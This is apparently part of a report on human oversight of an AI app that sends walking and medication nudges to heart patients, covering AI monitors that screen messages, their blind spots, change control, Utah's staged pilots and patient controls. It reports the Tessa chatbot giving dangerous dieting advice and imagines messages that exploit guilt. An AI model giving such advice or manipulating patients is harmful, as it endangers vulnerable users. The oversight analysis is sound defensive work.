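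Detecting rare harm requires a very large comparison group. Suppose 2% of heart patients go into hospital each month, and the network leaves 5,000 of its 100,000 patients without nudges. With one month of data, the network would have an 80% chance of detecting a harmful effect only if the nudges put about 540 extra people in hospital. A longer comparison or a larger group would detect smaller effects, but no realistic comparison would pick up 20 harmful messages a day. To find those, the network would need to search among the patients most at risk.

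### Choosing which patients a person should see

Software can pass only selected cases to staff. Laux gives the example of social media, where companies delete many posts automatically and software picks out a small fraction for people to judge. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot in which an AI from the company Legion renews existing prescriptions. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person.

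Rules like these suit clear danger signs. Deciding who should get the remaining staff time is harder. *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (Albers, Melo and colleagues, 2025) studied this question with 679 daily smokers and vapers. Participants had up to five sessions with a chatbot that gave them short activities to prepare for quitting. Between sessions, each participant had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. The coaches were psychology students who spent five to ten minutes on each message.

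The messages had little clear effect on the next activity, but people who had received one earlier put a quarter of a standard deviation more effort into later activities. The team then used the data to simulate different ways of allocating the coaches' time. After 100 rounds, average effort on a scale from 0 to 10 was 6.32 if nobody ever got feedback and 6.97 if everyone always did. It was highest, at 7.08, when the coaches left out people who already thought preparing to quit was important but either lacked confidence or didn't want feedback. Coaches could drop about half of all feedback without much loss of effort.

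These are simulations of paid online participants, and the study didn't measure whether anyone stopped smoking. Its ethical finding matters more for the hospital. The model that produced the most effort gave priority to people who were already doing well and wanted feedback. In a questionnaire, 449 participants preferred to give more feedback to people who were struggling or had waited longest. It is hard to satisfy both aims, because people who were struggling tended to want feedback less and benefit less from it.

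A hospital could make the same choice without noticing. If software had nurses call the patients whose step counts would rise most, it might pass over the 68-year-old woman, whose falling step count makes her look like someone who doesn't respond. For safety, the software should choose patients by their risk of harm, even when a call is unlikely to get them walking.

The threshold also determines whether selecting patients saves time. At six minutes per patient, calling 1% of the 100,000 patients each day would take 100 hours, or 12 to 13 shifts. If 10% of patients had three days of falling steps, calling them would take 125 shifts, nearly as many as reading every message. The network would do better to combine signs, such as falling steps and a recent call about breathing.

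### Using AI to check the messages

A second AI model can check all 200,000 messages before they go out. Santilli and colleagues include such a check in their design, but accept that it adds delay and could become a bottleneck.

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. On an ordinary day it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful messages, along with about 2,000 harmless ones. Nurses would need about 11 hours to read them all, the same as for the random sample. That sample would contain a harmful message only about once in five days. Even if the nurses missed half of the 18 harmful messages flagged each day, they would still stop nine. Flagged messages have to wait until a nurse reads them, but delaying 1% of messages does patients little harm.

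These figures apply only if the monitor has the information that makes a message recognisably harmful. Without the record of Friday's call, for example, it would pass the river message. If it lacked the deciding fact for half of the harmful messages, it would flag nine of the other ten, and the nurses would stop four or five of those.

A second monitor would catch only about one more message a day, even if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Together, the two would flag nearly all of the ten visible cases but still miss the ten hidden ones. Giving the first monitor access to the phone records could expose up to nine of those hidden cases. Models can also share other blind spots, for instance if they learned from similar text or follow instructions from the same provider. A monitor that judges one message at a time will also miss a pattern of guilt-inducing messages over a month,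 as would a nurse who reviewed them the same way.

The network can look for the monitor's blind spots by building test messages from real incidents. It should also keep a small random sample of the messages the monitor passed, since the flagged messages don't show what it missed. The people who read that sample need each patient's full record, or they will have the same blind spots as the monitor.

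Laux thought people would probably need help from AI to oversee complex systems, but found that the draft AI Act didn't specify how much help was allowed. He read the draft as leaving the final decision to a person. A monitor that only flags messages fits that reading, and one that blocks them arguably does too, as long as staff can see and release what it blocked.

### When an approved chatbot changes

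All these checks apply to the version of the app that staff tested. Version control records what was running and when. Oralytics saved the data behind each decision, the probability of sending a message, the code version and the starting values for its random numbers, so researchers could rerun any decision later. For the heart-patient app, the record would also need the version of the language model and its instructions. A draft law in Utah would make hospitals state in writing which version of each AI tool is running and who is told when it fails, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

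A record helps to explain a fault afterwards, but to prevent one, someone has to approve changes before they take effect. Engineers call this change control. It failed in the well-known case of Tessa, a chatbot run on behalf of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Tessa offered a programme to prevent eating disorders. Psychologists had written its replies in advance and tested the programme in a randomised trial.

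In May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell published screenshots of her conversation with Tessa. The chatbot had advised her to lose weight by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed and to weigh herself regularly, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline. Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, had added generative AI in an upgrade. NEDA said it hadn't known about or approved the change, while Cass said the contract covered it.

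Tessa began with what looks like the strongest of the seven controls, a library that experts had written and tested. The upgrade let the chatbot go beyond the library, so the trial was no longer evidence that its answers were safe. A user discovered the problem in public, but even a short list of test questions that included "How can I lose weight?" would probably have exposed it before release.

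Utah has written change control into a contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the acne-treatment company Nolla Health incorporates the company's safety protocol, and any amendment needs the written approval of all parties. Such a requirement would have settled the dispute between NEDA and Cass if the protocol had described which model the chatbot used. The agreement also bars Nolla from excluding its liability for harm in its terms of service.

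Because nobody can sign off on every change to a system that learns daily, the network could approve the learning method and the limits within which the policy may change. Anything else, such as a new language model, a new topic or a higher daily maximum, would need a new signature. If the supplier of the language model can update it without notice, the provider has to fix the version in its contract or rerun its tests continually.

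### Loosening supervision in stages

Nolla's app issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults in Utah without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how doctors' supervision loosens during the one-year pilot:

| Stage | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
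| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or tablets. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations, but this figure doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the magazine that the pilot also raises questions under federal law, which a state can't waive.

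Staged supervision is sensible because people check most closely when they know least. But they have to check more cases when errors could do more harm. If doctors find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for acne cream. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the heart-patient app's messages are harmful, nurses would have to read 30,000 without finding a harmful one. This would take 167 hours, or twice that (about 42 shifts) if they miss half of the harmful messages. Even the longer check is manageable for a launch, but it would give less assurance about a learning system, whose policy may be different a month later.

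Setting a number of patients also does not determine what should happen if the doctors find errors. A network that copied the scheme should decide beforehand how many errors would keep the app at its current stage and how many would send it back to an earlier one.

Utah's older pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, has stricter review requirements. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and will then sample about 10%. At that rate, the heart-patient network would have to read 20,000 messages a day, which would take 14 shifts. If reviewers missed half of the harmful messages they read, they would have a 64% chance of catching at least one of the day's 20, but 19 would still get through on average. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising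 every renewal in November 2026, and that the state's medical licensing board had recommended in April that the pilot be suspended.

The UK has approached the question across its whole health service. The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, groups its recommendations under three themes: proportionate lifecycle regulation; system-wide responsibility and safe management; and trust, transparency and predictability. Lifecycle regulation follows a product both before and after launch, and Utah's stages are one way to do that for a single product.

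The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, report that patients and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight. They describe the challenge as letting AI and people each do what they are good at. For the heart-patient app, that supports moving nurses from reading routine encouraging messages to phoning patients who may be in trouble.

### Supervising the supervisors

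All of this depends on people who may be poorly trained, too busy or under pressure to keep the app running. Laux proposes planning for these weaknesses. He argues that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, and he derives six principles for overseeing AI from that idea. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital network.

| Laux's principle | What it could mean for the app |
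|---|---|
| Justification | Overseers record why they kept or removed a topic |
| Periodical mandates | Permission to run the app expires every six months unless the network renews it |
| Collective decisions | A cardiologist, a nurse and a patient representative decide together |
| Limited competence of institutions | The software company can't decide alone that its own alert was harmless |
| Justiciability and accountability | A patient can challenge a decision and get an answer |
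| Transparency | The network publishes error rates, stops and changes |

Laux designed the principles mainly for public bodies and doesn't claim that they remove all risk. They address conflicts of interest, which better software can't fix. If one hospital manager is responsible for both the step counts and the stop button, every alert creates such a conflict. Committees are slow, so the nurse on duty should be able to halt a topic alone, and the committee should decide whether to restart it.

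These controls cover most of what Article 14 requires the provider to make possible. Alerts and samples let overseers monitor the app, and a stop that leaves tablet reminders running is a better "safe state" than one that ends all messages. Overseers would still need the switch for each patient and topic. Hard limits that staff can't lift are compatible with the article if they only prevent messages, because a nurse can still phone the patient. A limit that kept her from stopping a message would be much harder to defend. Laux makes a similar point about aircraft in which the automated system can overrule the pilot.

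Utah's draft law would be stricter about what counts as a check. Nonalgorithmic explains that "meaningful review" under the draft means that a clinician evaluates a specific output for a specific person before that person receives it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does checking afterwards or letting an output go ahead unless someone stops it. A clinical AI system without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. It is unclear whether a suggestion to walk would be a clinical action under the draft. But the draft uses the word "review" accurately, so a hospital that relies on samples and alerts should tell patients that it supervises the app, not that it reviews their messages.

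Article 14 requires human oversight, which is broader than reviewing each message, so supervising the system is probably enough for messages that encourage walking. It isn't enough for advice on missed doses, because sample checks or alerts would reveal a mistake too late.

The staffing is realistic, at about 15 shifts a day compared with 139 to read every message. The random sample and the monitor's flagged messages would take about 11 hours a day each, and calls to 1% of patients would take 100 hours. It is uncertain whether this would make the oversight "effective", because the best-documented example is a tooth-brushing app with 79 participants. A hospital would have to publish its own figures on how many harmful messages got through.

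## Whether the person being nudged can act as overseer

When staff read one message in a hundred, the patient is the only person who sees the other 99. Patients can also notice symptoms that no dashboard shows, such as shortness of breath. The number of patients who could check messages grows with the app, while the number of nurses doesn't.

Patients also know when a message is wrong for them, even if a nurse checking its wording would find nothing to object to. Most of the 29 participants in *Utilizing Digital Health to Collect Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in Prostate Cancer* turned notifications on, but those with advanced disease preferred not to get them because the notifications reminded them how ill they were. In *Phone Messaging to Prompt Physical Activity and Social Support*, a diabetes pilot, most people liked having a daily step goal, but one found missing it "traumatizing".

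A hospital can't meet its legal duty by naming patients as overseers, since private users aren't deployers. But patients could still do part of the oversight if the app gave them the means.

### Six controls for the heart-patient app

| Control | What it could look like | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | She replaces 7,000 steps with "enough energy for the garden" | The software may go on learning from steps alone |
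| Limits on frequency and tone | One message a day, and none about family | Software has to recognise tone, and sometimes won't |
| Explanation | "You got this because you haven't logged this morning's tablet" | The timing is partly random, so there isn't always a reason to give |
| Pause | No walking messages until Monday | She has to think of it when she feels ill |
| Opt-out | Walking messages end and tablet reminders stay | If the only choice is all or nothing, she loses the reminders too |
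| Complaint | A "wrong for me" button under each message | Nothing improves unless someone reads the complaints |

Shang and colleagues make a meaningful opt-out one of their conditions for ethical health nudges, and they call for independent oversight as well.

The provider should prevent the learning algorithm from influencing any of these settings. If the app can learn when a patient is most likely to say yes to "Shall we raise your goal?", her settings will partly reflect the app's persuasion.

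### A watch that lets people choose the target

*WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartwatch system that lets users choose which habit it interrupts. Someone who wants to stop biting her nails performs the movement up to ten times, for ten seconds each, while the watch records it. Software already trained on other people's movements then learns to recognise hers. The watch vibrates when it detects the habit, at most once every five minutes. In tests on recorded movements, accuracy was 76.8% after one example and 87.7% after ten.

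The team then tested the system on 21 people, who watched videos in a quiet room on two days. On one day the watch vibrated when it detected the habit, and on the other it vibrated every ten minutes regardless. Compared with the half hour before the reminders began, time spent on the habit fell by 64% with the detection-based reminders and by 35% with the fixed ones.

Participants had chosen their own habit on both days, so the difference between the days reflects the value of good timing. The study did not test whether people do better with a target they chose than with one a hospital chose for them. The reminders lasted only 90 minutes a session, and the participants were young adults who already wanted to stop the habit.

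The watch raised about 1.5 false alarms an hour, and participants could recognise them, since people generally know whether they have just bitten their nails. But in the interviews, three participants said they felt the watch vibrate harder on the detection day, although the setting was identical. Some also believed they had performed the habit more often that day, when the recordings showed they had done so less. Participants could therefore judge whether a reminder came at the right moment, but some misjudged how strong the reminders were and how their own behaviour had changed.

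Three other people wore the watch at home for three days. One found the alerts disruptive during focused work, and another wanted the system to learn more about their preferences over time. Choosing a target once at the start doesn't give people lasting control.

### How many people use the settings

A control protects only the people who use it. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, 62% of 3,300 people who had installed the health app did not have push notifications enabled. Presumably some had refused them and others had never made a choice. If the heart-patient app also relied on push notifications and the same share of its patients did not have them enabled, 62,000 patients would get no reminder to take their tablets unless they opened the app.

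Fewer people seem to use finer controls. In *Use, Usability, and Experience Testing of a Digital Health Intervention*, 40 of 225 participants in a kidney disease programme (18%) used the tools for setting goals and planning actions. But low use doesn't always mean lack of interest. In *Using mHealth for Primary Prevention of Dementia*, 16 of the 50 people who installed the extended version of an app used its main tailoring feature. Of the other 34 people, 13 had picked themes that didn't include it, and 21 had received too few notifications for it to appear.

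Defaults matter even when users can change them. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, studied 19,233 users of Drink Less, a British app that by default reminds people at 11 a.m. each day to fill in their drinking diary. Users could change the time, but they were about four times as likely to open the app in the hour after 11 as in the hour before, which suggests that many kept the default.

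Patients who accept their task may behave differently. In *Comparability of a provisioned device versus bring your own device*, none of the 60 people with chronic lung disease reported disabling the reminders on their own phone, and almost half added other reminders, such as setting an alarm or asking a relative to remind them.

Providers can't count on good controls to attract users either. In *Self-Monitoring App Preferences for Sun Protection*, people preferred reminders they could customise, but customisation mattered least of five features when they chose between apps. The hospital should therefore require good controls in its contract and set defaults that are safe for a patient who never opens the settings page.

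### Whether nudges still work when people know about them

An explanation under each message may not protect patients, because most experiments since 2009 have found that nudges still work when people are aware of them. The philosopher Luc Bovens had written that year that nudges "work best in the dark".

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference is doubtful because it disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. For health choices the estimate was 0.05 (−0.18 to 0.28), so disclosure could make nudges either more or less effective.

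Most of these experiments also tested something very different from sixty personalised messages a month. About 88% of the results concern defaults, such as a pre-ticked box, and only two results come from field experiments. Both are from *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, which tested three nudges towards healthier food and found that disclosing them made no clear difference.

Disclosure may fail to weaken nudges partly because people don't take it in. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in several studies about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed that an option had been ticked in advance, and fewer than 60% noticed even when a message pointed it out.

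A disclosure can even add pressure. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that telling people about a default in advance made them more likely to go along with it. Michaelsen warns that a disclosure can act as a second nudge, and cites one that told participants their compliance would guarantee the success of the research. The heart-patient app could make the same mistake with "We send these because your care team wants you to recover". A plainer version would be "This message is meant to get you to walk more. You can turn these off here."

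These findings remove a provider's excuse for secrecy, because explaining a nudge probably reduces its effect only slightly, if at all. They also mean that openness is a weak safeguard, because if patients respond to a nudge just as much after reading the explanation, the explanation hasn't made them better at resisting it.

### Asking the influenced person to judge the influence

The main objection to recipients as overseers is that a nudge works on the same judgement they need to decide whether it is acceptable. *Nudgeability* notes that many people who are nudged don't spontaneously notice it. They can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and even those who do notice may see no reason to report it if it has won them over.

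The objection is right about influence, but it doesn't apply to everything an overseer checks. A patient who has been persuaded to walk can still notice that her chest hurts, or that she never walked by the river on Sunday. She can also set limits before the messages start, or review a month of them when she is calm. How much this helps depends on the patient, as three invented cases show.

A man of 61 wants to be fit for a hiking holiday. He sets his own goal, ignores a prompt when he has a cold, and turns off messages after six. If the app influences him, it mostly pushes him towards something he would choose anyway, so the objection that he can't oversee an app that influences him has little force. But he may aim too high. Six weeks after a heart attack, he might raise his goal to 20,000 steps, and he won't complain about an app that encourages him. His doctors need to set a limit that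 he can't raise himself.

The 54-year-old man with depression, whose messages from the app kept mentioning his family, is much less able to act as overseer. If he already believes he is a burden, a message that implies it will seem true to him, and he may see nothing to report. Using the pause button also takes initiative, which depression can reduce. When he does press it, he may be protecting himself or withdrawing from everyone, and the app has no way to distinguish the two.

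He could still answer an easier question, such as "Did this week's messages leave you feeling better or worse?" He could answer "worse" without identifying manipulation, and a nurse could then read the whole month's messages in order. During a better week, he could also bar the app from mentioning his family, and the app could wait a day before lifting that limit.

A 72-year-old woman with cognitive impairment after a stroke has trouble remembering recent events. She takes her morning tablet but forgets to log it, so the app reminds her. She doesn't remember taking the tablet, so she takes another. As far as she knows, nothing has gone wrong, so she has nothing to report. She also may not remember agreeing to a goal, or know whether she has had the same message once or five times today.

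Her opinion still counts. She may be able to say that the buzzing upsets her, and one large stop button would let her turn it off. But someone else has to make sure the tablet reminders are safe, for instance by having them prompt her to check a pill box marked with the days of the week.

### What a carer can add

A husband or daughter may notice the second tablet, or that the patient is breathless on the stairs. Carers know the patient better than a nurse monitoring a dashboard does, and they cost the hospital nothing.

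But a carer can also be wrong about what the patient needs. One participant in *Habit Formation in Wearable Activity Tracker Use Among Older Adults* had a daughter who set the tracker's goal at 10,000 steps a day. The participant found that a bit too much and cut it to 4,000. If the daughter had controlled the settings, the goal would have stayed at 10,000.

Giving a carer access to the messages also raises a privacy problem. The depressed man's messages quote what he typed about his wife, so she would learn that he feels like a burden if she could read them. He might then stop typing honestly, and the nurse would lose her best warning. Some patients also have no carer, or have one who contributes to the problem.

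A reasonable compromise is to let the patient choose the carer and decide what the carer can see. The carer could then pause walking messages or report a concern, but not raise a goal or send more prompts. Stopping tablet reminders should need a nurse's agreement, because a carer who finds them irritating may not know what the tablets prevent.

### An AI that works for the patient

All these controls leave the hospital's app in charge of the nudging. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes to replace centrally controlled nudges with AI that serves each person's own inquiry. He accepts that people will need AI to cope with ever more choices, but worries that if the AI steers those choices towards goals someone else has set, the result is "autocomplete for life", in which people's priorities are no longer their own.

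Koralus thinks personalisation makes this worse because it removes the shared experience that public criticism depends on. If every patient saw the same poster about salt, they could discuss it and complain together, but when 100,000 patients each get different messages, none of them can tell whether a strange one is a fault or a policy. He expects a general notice that the AI may contain nudges to be as useless as a cookie banner.

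Koralus's model for a better system is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the important questions but doesn't push a particular answer. A judgement is the student's own if it would survive those questions, whoever raised them. Koralus wants the AI to help people reach such judgements without overloading them. Users would own and configure their systems and could choose among competing products, and privacy would be strong enough to protect freedom of thought.

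For the woman of 68, such a system might replace the river message with "You've walked less for three days. Do you know why?" If she answered that she couldn't get her breath, it could tell her to ring the hospital now. The question has an advantage over a nudge because it brings out her breathlessness, which nobody else knew about. The hospital could add the question to its existing app without adopting the rest of the proposal.

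The rest is a philosophical argument that nobody has tested on patients, and it leaves several problems open:

- Questions can manipulate too. "What would your wife do without you?" is a question, and Koralus agrees that the grammatical form guarantees nothing. The system itself has to be seeking the truth, and a patient has no easy way to check that it is.
- Someone has to decide which questions matter. Koralus would let users draw on communities they choose to join, but a heart patient might join one that distrusts heart medicines.
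- A patient may configure her AI to spare her things she needs to hear. Koralus himself doubts that anyone would buy an agent that confronted them with gruesome health warnings.
- Strong privacy would keep the hospital from reading messages or comparing patients, so it would lose most of the supervision that can reveal a rare fault.
- The woman with memory problems needs a safe reminder at nine o'clock more than she needs a dialogue.

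### What patients can report and what they can't

| Failure | Can the patient report it? | What an outside overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement about her own day | Yes, at once | Find out whether others got the same error |
| A walking prompt despite symptoms | Yes, if she makes the connection or the app asks | Respond to the symptom |
| Too many messages, or a tone she dislikes | Yes | Check that the app obeys her limits |
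| Wrong advice about a tablet | Rarely | Approve it beforehand or remove it |
| Weeks of appeals to guilt | She may report feeling worse, but not why | Read the messages in sequence |
| A goal that serves someone else | Only if the app shows who set it | Examine the goals and the reward |
| An alert to the nurse that the app never sent | No | Search the records for missed warning signs |
| Worse messages for one group of patients | No | Compare groups |

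Patients' reports could be very valuable for catching the failures that patients can see. Suppose again that 20 of the app's 200,000 daily messages are harmful, and that patients report one in ten of those. Staff would hear of two harmful messages a day, while the random sample described earlier would find one every ten days if reviewers missed half of the harmful messages they read.

If patients also complained about one harmless message in 1,000, staff would have about 200 complaints to read. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours, slightly less than the random sample. But the one-in-ten rate is a guess, and it would be close to zero for failures that patients can't see, so complaints can't replace the sample or the checks on medication.

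Complaints also come only from people who are still using the app. By day 22, half of the Drink Less users had stopped using it, which Bell and colleagues defined as not opening it for a week. Some will have reached their goal or lost interest, but a patient whom the messages have hurt may also leave without pressing any button. To find out, the hospital would have to phone some of the patients who stop using the app.
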